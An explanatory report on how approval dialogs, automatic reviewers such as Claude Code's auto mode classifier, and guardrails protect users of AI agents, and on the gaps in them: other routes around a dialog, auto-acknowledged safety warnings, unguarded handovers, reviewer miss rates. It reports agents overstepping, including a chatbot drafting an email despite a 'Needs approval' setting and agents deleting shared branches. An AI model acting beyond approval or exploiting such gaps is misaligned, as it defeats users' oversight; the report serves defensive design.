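# Whether approval safeguards built for human interfaces hold when AI agents act through APIs and other agents

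## What an approval boundary is and what it assumes

An approval boundary is a point where an AI agent must wait for someone's consent before acting. An agent here is a language model that chooses actions in a loop and carries them out through tools, such as programs that send email, edit files or move money. The familiar form is a dialog box. Before the agent takes an action with consequences, the product shows the proposed action to a person, who presses yes or no.

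*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent user prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode prompted the user before every action covered by its permission settings, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Whether such an approval boundary still holds when an agent runs without a screen or hands its work to another agent depends on the mechanism behind the dialog.

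### What happens under the click

Suppose a person asks an assistant to pay a plumber's invoice for $240. The assistant reads the invoice, and a box appears with the question "Send this payment?" The person clicks yes, and the payment goes through.

The model has produced a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and argument values. Here the tool might be named `send_payment`, with an amount, a payee and an account number as arguments. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives an example with the same structure, in which the tool name is `get_weather` and the input is a location in San Francisco. The model has not sent any money. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

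The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls. It gives the model the conversation and a list of available tools, receives the model's calls, executes them, returns the results, and repeats the cycle until the model replies without calling a tool. An approval boundary is a pause that the harness inserts between receiving a call and executing it, though the loop works just as well without one.

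Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a well-documented example of how a harness decides when to stop and ask. Its users write deny, ask and allow rules. The harness checks each call against them in that order and applies the first rule that matches, so a broad deny rule blocks a call even if a narrower allow rule also matches. When an ask rule applies, the harness shows the user a prompt. An example in Anthropic's documentation has a short description, "Run the test suite", above the actual command. The user can approve the command, approve it and skip future prompts for commands of that form, approve it and switch to automatic review, or reject it.

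Once the person approves the payment, the harness runs the tool. The tool is probably a short piece of code that calls the bank's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that other programs may make to the bank's computers without going through a screen. To show that it is authorized, the code attaches a credential that the harness has stored, perhaps since the person linked the account. This is often a bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. The bank's server checks the token and pays the plumber.

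In this ordinary design, the bank receives no information about the dialog, so the same request with the same token would look identical if nobody had clicked anything. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) similarly note that a service receiving a fixed API key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised program that holds the key. The click controls the harness, so the person's protection depends on how well the harness secures the token.

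Anthropic runs web searches, web fetches and some code on its own servers rather than in the developer's harness. It usually notifies the developer's program only after these calls finish, so a confirmation dialog in the developer's application comes too late to stop them. The developer's main decision is whether to enable these tools.

### Whose authority the payment uses

When a bank receives a payment request, it has to establish who is asking (authentication) and decide whether that party may make the payment (authorization). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines both terms in a glossary that is still useful. It also defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit of accountability.

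When a person uses a bank's own website, there is one obvious principal, but an agent adds more. Surapani and colleagues arrange them in five layers: the human user, the operator who configures and deploys the agent, the main agent, any subagents, and the services that carry out the action. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. The payment assistant might start one to search a mailbox for unpaid invoices, and the person's authority would then pass through the assistant to the subagent. Security researchers call a program in this chain a confused deputy if it uses its own authority for a party who lacks that authority.

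Authentication can succeed at every link while authorization fails. One reason is that commonly used scopes, the sets of actions and resources that a grant of permission covers, are coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `email.send` does not specify the recipient, the content or the task. If a person approved only the plumber's $240 payment on the screen, a token with a comparable scope for payments would also permit many others, including a transfer to a stranger.

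The model's decision to call a tool does not close this gap. Surapani and colleagues say system designers should treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself. They worry that models are unreliable in this role, though they do not assume that models are malicious. One reason for the unreliability is prompt injection, where the model treats text in a web page, message or document, such as an invoice, as an instruction.

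### The Model Context Protocol

An assistant that can pay bills, read mail and book trains needs a connection to each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for making these connections, and its maintainers compare it to a USB-C port. Anthropic donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to the MCP blog. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold rise within the year.

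A service, such as the bank, runs an MCP server that offers tools. The assistant's application contains an MCP client, which requests the list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and expected arguments. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a call with the tool's name and argument values, and the server returns a result.

The current revision of the standard recommends asking for user consent but does not require it. Technical standards distinguish MUST, a requirement, from SHOULD, a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that servers MUST validate inputs and implement access controls. It also states that there SHOULD always be a human able to deny a tool call, and that clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the arguments before sending them. The standard does not prescribe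 a form of interaction with the user, so a client with no dialog can still conform.

The required fields of an MCP tool call also don't record whether a person approved it. They contain only the tool name and arguments, plus metadata giving the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. An MCP server that needs to confirm approval has to do so some other way.

Servers can also attach hints to their tools, for instance that a tool only reads data or that its changes are destructive. According to the maintainers' March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, most of these hints bear on whether the client should ask before making the call. The maintainers also insist that clients treat the hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted. That caution seems well placed, because a harness that skips the prompt for every tool labeled read-only lets the tool's supplier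 decide when to ask.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Computer security researchers had general answers to such problems long before language models existed. Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information, and two apply directly to agents.

Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. For the payment assistant, this would mean something like a token that can pay only the plumber, only up to $240 and only today. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for the principle mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors. It also leaves investigators fewer privileged programs to audit when something goes wrong.

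Complete mediation is the rule that a system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder meant this to include startup, recovery from failure and maintenance, and they noted that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since someone's authority may have changed in the meantime. An "always allow" button carries the same risk because it stores an earlier approval for reuse.

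Saltzer and Schroeder thought these principles worked best as warnings, not absolute rules, with a violation marking a part of the design that deserves a careful look. Surapani and colleagues apply complete mediation to agents by checking each tool call, because that is where a model's plan affects the outside world. Engineers use the term "per-call authorization" for a decision made at that point, on the call's actual argument values.

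### Asking and refusing

The 1975 glossary's term for an approval step is "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access. The rule gives human judgment a chance to intervene and so discourages abuse. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished this modest aim from protection. Many commercial systems of their day had features that caught mistakes but could not stop a determined user, and the two men considered it an error to claim that such features provided any security.

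A confirmation dialog may be backed by an enforcement point, which is code outside the model that the action must pass through and that can refuse it. This is the case if the payment tool runs only after the harness has received approval, and only the harness can reach the token. The dialog may instead appear only because the product's instructions tell the model to check with the user before paying. The user sees the same dialog when the model complies, but if the model fails to ask, nothing else prevents the payment. Such a product has only an interface-level safeguard, one that exists solely in the user interface or the conversation.

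For Claude Code, Anthropic distinguishes written instructions, which influence what the model attempts, from permission rules, which the harness enforces whatever the model attempts. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin pose two questions for anyone configuring an agent: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" The operating system enforces limits on what the agent can touch, so they hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing, while a rule about when to ask depends on somebody giving a good answer.

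### Four assumptions behind a yes

The click on the payment dialog protects the person's money if the person is present to answer, they see the real action, the approval covers only that action, and no other route leads to the same effect. All four conditions may well hold for someone at a desk with one assistant and one bank account. Each becomes less likely to hold with a particular change in how people use agents.

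In a headless run, a script, a schedule or an API request starts the agent with nobody at a screen, as in an overnight job that settles invoices. When a call in such a run would need approval, the harness waits, refuses or goes ahead, depending on its configuration. Claude Code has one mode that denies any call it would otherwise ask about and another that skips the prompts, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments. Developers who build on the same software can also send the approval request to their own function, as Anthropic's developer documentation describes, and that function need not involve a person. Even a person who is present may not help much. Michael and Roesner cite research in which users faced with too many prompts grant more than they should.

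Subagents make it harder for users to see what they are approving. A person might approve "find and settle the outstanding invoices" and never see the individual payments, which another agent requests later. Whether the user is shown those requests depends on the harness. Even a single agent can mislead the user about what needs approval. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. The underlying request was marked as not requiring approval, and Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The researchers could not inspect the product's internal workings, which may have changed since. An email draft is a mild case, but a user who chose that setting had good reason to expect to be asked first.

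The assumption that an approval covers only one action is weaker whenever the user can have the answer remembered. In Claude Code, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command normally saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Anthropic sensibly offers the option only where the prompt can display everything it would allow. Michael and Roesner found looser controls in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Once a session had access to a folder, they could find no way within the app to revoke it, and old sessions kept the access when a user reopened them. Delegation extends the approval further. If the assistant passes its payment token to an outside service, that service gets all the authority within the token's scope. The token does not carry the $240 figure shown on the screen unless someone builds a way to include it.

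Direct API access undermines the assumption that there is no other route, because any program with the token can call the bank without passing through the harness that displays the dialog. The same problem arises inside a single product whenever two tools reach the same thing. According to a University of Vermont IT guide, Claude Code can reach files both through its built-in file tools and through programs it starts from the command line, and a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Anthropic's documentation describes the same limit in its command rules, which match the text of a command and do not form a security boundary around the program that the command starts.

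Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's agent mode reached Gmail through its remote browser without the approval that ChatGPT required for another route into the mailbox. They could not set any permissions for that browser.

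## How well people and automatic reviewers judge permission requests

When an agent skips a permission dialog, its user loses only the protection the dialog would have provided. A dialog can stop a mistaken payment or a leaked password if the user reads and understands the request, but it adds little except delay if the user approves out of habit. During 2026, several groups studied which of these users usually do, mostly with coding agents. Some also tested the separate AI models that now answer many permission requests in place of people.

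### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts gradually stop paying close attention to them.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, and if one in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5% of all commands. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This difference is some further evidence of fatigue, but developers may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

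Users' settings seem more informative. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, so those users already had very little human review.

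### What people catch

Alex Wauters built a browser game in which the player supervises a coding agent and approves or denies its commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzes 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs. Mean accuracy was 66.3%, so the average player missed about one threat in three. About 7% of players approved every prompt. Another 35.2% caught every threat, but some did so by blocking nearly everything. Only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

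Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands and 35% of those that overstepped the task's scope, for instance by reading a file of cloud credentials. They missed `npm run analyze` most often, with 64.7% approving it. `npm run` executes whatever script the project has stored under that name, and this one sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script in a log just above the prompt. Players also wrongly blocked a routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time.

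The one-in-three figure does not transfer easily to real work. Around 34% of the commands in the game were threats, far more than a developer would normally see, and the players knew they were being tested. Both facts should have made them more alert, though the time limit should have made them less accurate. I trust the game's comparison between kinds of command more than its overall score.

In an Anthropic study that comes closer to ordinary conditions, 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor did coding work in a prepared environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue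 so far.

Two facts weaken the result somewhat. The testers had no stake in the project, and a developer looking at a command aimed at their own production database would probably do better. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its product.

People without a software background have trouble judging permission requests too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that participants who decided whether to approve each action individually let through about 40% of the overreach.

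A second group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and let through about 60%. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at the moment of action, when they tended to say yes. In a third group, a model reviewed the actions and let through about 46%. The gap between the model and the first group is well within the margins of error Yan gives for the other comparisons, so the study does not show which of the two is better.

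These catch rates range from 14% to 66%, and part of the spread must come from how often threats appeared. Threats made up a third or more of the decisions in the game and in Yan's study, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one threat in a long run of harmless prompts, which seems closer to real use.

### Careful reviewers of code, casual approvers of actions

Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still often approve some kinds of action without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about both habits. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers, 65 of 97 (67%) did so, a difference that chance could easily explain.

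Reviewing permission requests and later reviewing the code protect against different things. A command can delete data, and a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code. Across the seven kinds of action in the survey, the share of developers who often approved requests without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet, outside APIs and connected tools.

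Respondents who knew about the risks tended to be less careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many requests they approve. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely. Those who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed in the code, were more careful about four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands.

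This evidence is limited because the respondents described their own behavior and were not a representative sample. Approving a request without close review is also not necessarily a mistake, since a developer may sensibly do so for a network request from an isolated test machine. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, found that people vary their scrutiny with the importance of the task, the time available, their trust in the agent and the consequences of the action. Some apparent carelessness is probably this sort of triage. Still, it seems unsafe to assume that a team that reviews code well also judges permission requests well.

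### How Claude Code's auto mode reviews an action

In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, handles most of the approvals that a person would otherwise give. Anthropic illustrates the need for this with an incident from its own log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

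The review begins before the agent proposes an action. When the agent fetches a web page, opens a file or runs a command, a separate check on Anthropic's servers scans the resulting content for signs of prompt injection. If it finds any, the agent receives a warning along with the content.

When the agent proposes an action, the harness applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, but suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. It then lets most file reads and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, partly because developers can inspect and reverse those edits. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

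The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, the second reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, that material consists of the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from read-only lookups, and the project's standing instructions. The harness withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also withholds tool results, where hostile text would most likely appear. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier has no way to check whether the ID came from a real query or the agent made it up.

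The branch deletion would fail this review because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the person.

Subagents get additional checks. The classifier reads the task description before a subagent starts, because inside the subagent the parent agent's instruction replaces the user's message and so looks fully authorized. It then reviews the subagent's actions under the same rules as the parent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews all its actions again in case something the subagent read had misled it. This last check comes after the actions have happened and can only attach a warning to the results.

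Auto mode began as a research preview for Team plan customers (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, version 2.1.283 extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. That version was out by 12 November, when Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) used the later version 2.1.322 as its baseline. Scripted runs still start in the mode that requires approval.

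### How often the automatic reviewers are wrong

Anthropic tested the full sequence of checks on three sets of actions. The checks blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number", but it is imprecise because the set is so small. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

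The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. In most of the misses that its staff examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) hasn't clearly agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

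*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this weakness. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 prompts for routine work on software infrastructure. Each prompt makes the user's aim clear but leaves open which resources the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread, or how risky the action is. The prompts produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with a reference answer.

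Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. This was partly because 37% of all the actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier does not review. Among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. I agree, but ambiguous requests are common enough in ordinary work that the result deserves some weight.

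Anthropic's later test results look better. In its August study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the 1,053 testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

A third test, by Trajectory Labs, recorded no successes in 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode. This result is weak evidence about the reviewer, because the agents resisted almost every attack even with the permission checks bypassed. The test found an average success rate of 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models in that setting.

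A reviewer can lack relevant facts as well as clear consent. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common command for clearing out and rebuilding a program. The command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, where a separate file defines what "clean" means. A reviewer who reads only the command cannot tell which will happen. Many players in Wauters's game made mistakes for the same reason.

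Wu, Chen and colleagues tested auto mode on 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm. With auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval step. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely with auto mode, 44% compared with 57.4%. The study used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so the results reflect the design of auto mode more than Anthropic's product.

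Caper, a system tested by its own developers, runs each command in an isolated container, shows the reviewer what the command changed, and restores the earlier state if the reviewer refuses. When Caper replaced the usual classifier in Claude Code, harm fell from 14.8% to 10%. On a second set of 102 tasks, where the harm was hidden inside a tool, it fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. This suggests better information would help reviewers more than greater strictness. The method suits local files much better than payments or emails, which nobody can roll back.

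OpenAI has a comparable reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, which normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area enforced by the operating system. The reviewer judges requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases in three attack categories. These figures are close to Anthropic's, and each company was reporting on its own product.

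### What the error rates mean over 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and five of them are dangerous. The table applies some of the miss rates above to those five. The last column assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of one another.

| Reviewer and test | Miss rate | Expected misses out of 5 | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, August command test (Anthropic) | 11% | 0.6 | 44% |
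| Auto mode, 52 real overeager actions (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.9 | 61% |
| Players of the browser game (Wauters) | 34% | 1.7 | 87% |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81% | 4.1 | over 99% |
| Paid testers, August command test (Anthropic) | 86% | 4.3 | over 99% |

Only the first and last rows were measured on the same commands, so the table does not rank the reviewers. It does show that even a reviewer with a respectable miss rate will probably let a dangerous action through if the agent runs for long enough. At a 17% miss rate, the user should expect nearly one dangerous action to go ahead in every 1,000 actions.

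With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, auto mode would block about four of the 995 harmless actions as well as about four of the dangerous ones, so half of its refusals would be right. If only one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one refusal in six would be right. A person who had to look into every refusal might well begin to dismiss them, which would be another form of approval fatigue.

Five in 1,000 is probably too high for everyday work, since the Codex reviewer rejected seven of 10,000 actions in an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. An attack would shift the numbers the other way, because an attacker will look for actions the reviewer tends to miss.

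### Whether to hand over the decision

The best argument for an automatic reviewer is that its performance does not decline during long sessions. In Anthropic's August study, the classifier's block rate stayed flat as sessions went on, while the testers' rate fell by more than two thirds. An automatic reviewer also removes most interruptions. In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 of the 10,000 actions would have stopped for human approval under the manual setting, but only three did with the reviewer in place.

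Anthropic also examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had already flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. I would treat this comparison cautiously because users chose their own mode, a model graded the sessions, and people may use manual approval for their riskier work.

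The benefit of auto mode depends a good deal on what the user was doing before. Someone who had switched the prompts off gains a check. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Given how the testers performed, that advice protects a company only if the person it assigns reads the requests.

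A more basic worry is that one language model is judging another. Withholding the agent's explanations makes it harder for the agent to persuade the classifier, but the two may still misread a vague request in the same way, and in some configurations they are the same model. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead their own reviewer into approving commands, and they say it should not count as protection against a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions. Both companies say that automatic review does not guarantee safety.

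Outsiders also have trouble checking how auto mode reaches its decisions. Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code, as OpenAI has for its reviewer, but Claude Code users can print the classifier's default rules. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defenses for agents, could test auto mode only from inside Claude Code, on whichever calls the agent issued. Since version 2.1.208, the explanation for a refusal in most sessions has been the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier". Anthropic has also changed the classifier's default model and added many rules since Ji and colleagues published their results in April, so their 81% figure may no longer describe the current product.

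## What happens to a confirmation request when there is no screen

An overnight job that settles invoices may reach a payment that needs approval when nobody is there to give it. The harness pauses, and it can then refuse the payment, wait for somebody to come back, approve the payment automatically, or pass the decision to a function the developer wrote. All four behaviors occur in commercial products, and the outcome often depends on a default setting that the owner of the money has never seen.

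### Four ways to handle an unanswered request

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK (software development kit) is a code library for building agents on the software behind Claude Code. According to Anthropic, an application that sets no permission mode normally starts in one that denies any call needing approval, unless the developer has supplied a rule or function that approves it. If the call is denied, the plumber isn't paid, but the agent can carry on with the rest of its work.

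In its ordinary approval mode, CoCo, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, stops at the first confirmation prompt and waits if nobody is there to answer. Snowflake's *Permission modes* still recommends this mode for overnight automations, because the company considers a stalled run safer than a runaway agent with automatic approval. To avoid stalls, a user can run a new automation once while present and approve the tools it needs, so that later runs proceed without prompts. An approval for a database command covers only the exact statement shown, but an "always allow" answer for most other tools covers any arguments a later run supplies.

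CoCo also has a mode that approves nearly everything automatically. The setting applies to the whole machine, so a user who turns it on for one harmless chat turns it on for every project. A few tools still prompt in this mode, including those that read the clipboard or run code inside a live web page. Automatic approval is the default in a starter kit from Steel, a company that provides cloud browsers for agents to control. The kit, published in *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, accepts OpenAI's safety warnings unless the developer changes it.

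The Claude Agent SDK can also pass the request to the developer's code through a callback, a function that the SDK runs when it needs a decision. The callback might send a message to someone's phone, compare the payment with a limit, or return yes every time. OpenAI's computer-use guide has an example of a rule-based check, in which an agent fills in a visitor badge. The sample's `confirm` function involves no person and permits the agent only to type the name Mira into one field and click one button. This is probably a stricter check for that form than most people would provide.

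| Outcome | Example | Who decides | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Claude Agent SDK without a callback | The developer, through rules written in advance | The SDK denies calls that need approval |
| Wait | Snowflake's CoCo in its ordinary mode | The user, on returning | The automation stalls |
| Approve automatically | Steel's starter kit | Nobody at the time of the action | The kit accepts every safety warning |
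| Hand over to code | Claude Agent SDK with a callback | The developer's function | The function's answer applies |

A system "fails closed" if it leaves the action undone when no answer comes. Refusing and waiting both fail closed, automatic approval does not, and a callback does only if the developer writes it that way. A product can also combine these outcomes. For example, if CoCo's optional automatic reviewer crashes or takes too long, CoCo returns to the normal prompt, which leaves an overnight run waiting for someone to answer.

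### OpenAI's computer-using agent, with and without a user

Operator was a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025. Its model looked at screenshots and worked the mouse and keyboard as a person would. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance in a test of 100 everyday tasks without safeguards. Five of these were irreversible or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong recipient. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced this risk by about 90%.

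The model itself had to ask for these confirmations. On 607 test tasks that covered risky actions such as purchases and emails, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. In the other 8%, it didn't ask and the safeguard did nothing, so by itself this was an interface-level safeguard.

OpenAI backed up confirmation requests with "watch mode", which did not depend on the model's judgment. On sensitive sites such as email services, the product paused the agent and waited whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

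In March 2025, OpenAI offered the model to selected developers through its API. The developer's program now carried out the clicks, and the developer could change the model's standing instructions. OpenAI kept its checks for prompt injection and sensitive sites, supplied an isolated starter setup, and expanded its monitoring for misuse. It did not list watch mode among the API's safeguards, presumably because the user no longer had an OpenAI page to watch. Testers looked for missed confirmations, and OpenAI concluded that careful oversight by developers remained essential.

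The carried-over checks reached the developer as data. Microsoft's *computer use*, documentation for the same tool on Microsoft's cloud, lists three of them:

- The API examines the screenshot for malicious instructions.
- It checks whether the current web address is relevant to the conversation.
- It checks whether that address belongs to a sensitive site.

The two address checks work only if the developer's program supplies the address. When a check finds a problem, the API attaches a warning to the model's next call, in the `pending_safety_checks` field. The program must send the warning back as acknowledged before the run can continue. Microsoft tells developers to pass every warning to the end user.

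The API has no evident way to confirm that a person read the warning. In Microsoft's example, the acknowledgment repeats the warning's identifier, code and message but doesn't record who read it. The developer's program also sends the acknowledgment together with the next screenshot, which it would normally take after carrying out the action. So although the API can stop the conversation, only the program can prevent the action.

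At least one developer, who was automating a Windows computer, mistook the warning for a malfunction. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum titled *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, the developer asked how to stop the error or have the agent ignore it and continue.

Steel's starter kit acknowledges warnings automatically, so the developer's program runs without interruption. The company warns that this suits a demonstration but not production, where a person should approve each warning. In the TypeScript and Python versions, one setting turns off automatic acknowledgment. A warning then raises an error, and the developer still has to build the step that asks a person for approval. The Go version prints each warning as it accepts it, leaving a record without asking anyone for approval.

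### OpenAI's current rules on consent

OpenAI scheduled the 2025 API model for shutdown on July 23, 2026. The first sample program in its current guide stops when the API returns a safety warning, and OpenAI advises adding a human approval callback only if the application can handle one.

The accompanying consent rules put the responsibility on the developer's application. OpenAI writes, "The model's request to act is not user permission." It divides risky actions into three groups:

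- **The user must take over.** This applies to the final step of a password change and to bypassing a browser's security warning.
- **The agent must ask immediately beforehand.** This applies to financial transactions, deletions, messages to third parties and new software, among others.
- **Permission in the original request is enough.** This covers logging in to a site the user named, uploading files and renaming them.

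Under these rules, an unattended agent could do harmless work and anything in the last group that its instructions clearly allowed. The plumber's payment would have to wait until the application could reach someone.

Enforcing the rules is harder with the method OpenAI now recommends for its GPT-6 Astra model, in which the model writes a script to operate the browser or desktop. One script can fill in and submit a form 50 times within a single tool call. A person asked to approve the script before it runs sees a page of code instead of 50 submissions. OpenAI therefore tells developers to enforce permissions inside the functions that the script can use.

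OpenAI's sample adapter asks for approval before running each script, and OpenAI cautions that removing this prompt does not supply the missing controls. In the Ruby, Go and Java versions, the adapter treats input that ends without an answer as a no. The sample loop has no step for handling the API's safety warnings, which Microsoft describes as part of the computer tool's own calls. Developers who choose scripts should probably assume that their own checks are the main protection.

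### Where guardrails run in a three-agent workflow

A check can also fail to run in a workflow that somebody is watching. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building workflows from several agents, automatic checks are called guardrails. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer, and tool guardrails only on the function tools to which the developer has attached them. OpenAI's *Guardrails* adds that OpenAI's hosted tools and the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and applying code patches do not use tool guardrails.

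Suppose a developer splits the payment assistant into three agents. A front-desk agent takes the request, an invoice agent finds the bill, and a payment agent pays it. The developer gives every agent an input and an output guardrail, and attaches a tool guardrail to `send_payment`.

| Step | Guardrail that runs |
|---|---|
| 1. The user's request reaches the front-desk agent | Front-desk agent's input guardrail |
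| 2. The front-desk agent hands over to the invoice agent | **None** |
| 3. The invoice agent searches the mailbox with a function tool | **None** |
| 4. The invoice agent converts the bill with the built-in shell tool | **None** |
| 5. The invoice agent hands over to the payment agent | **None** |
| 6. The payment agent calls `send_payment` | The tool's guardrail |
| 7. The payment agent reports to the user | Payment agent's output guardrail |

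Four of the six guardrails on the agents never run. A hostile invoice would enter at step 3, and its text could influence the shell command at step 4 before any guardrail ran. The guardrail at step 6 can examine the payee and amount, but it needs something reliable to compare them with, and the money has gone by step 7.

Even the check at step 1 may come too late to stop a tool call, because the SDK by default runs an input guardrail alongside the model to save time. Developers can instead make the model wait for the guardrail to finish, which OpenAI suggests when a mistaken start would be costly or risky.

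For workflows like this, OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the effect. The SDK also has a separate approval feature. If a developer marks a tool as needing approval, the SDK holds a call to that tool until the application approves or rejects it, even after a handover or inside a nested agent. OpenAI lists shell commands among the feature's uses, so in the example the feature could stop the run at both step 4 and step 6.

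A pause of this kind does not guarantee that a person decides. OpenAI says the decision may come from "a person or policy", and its sample program prints "Approval required" for each pending call, then approves the call on the next line. That line is presumably a placeholder for a real decision, but a developer who copied the sample unchanged would have automatic approval labelled as human review.

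Applications built with the SDK also do not inherit the automatic reviewer that OpenAI supplies with Codex. For authorized cybersecurity work, where a mistaken command could damage someone else's system, OpenAI tells developers to build their own review and to block the action if that review times out.

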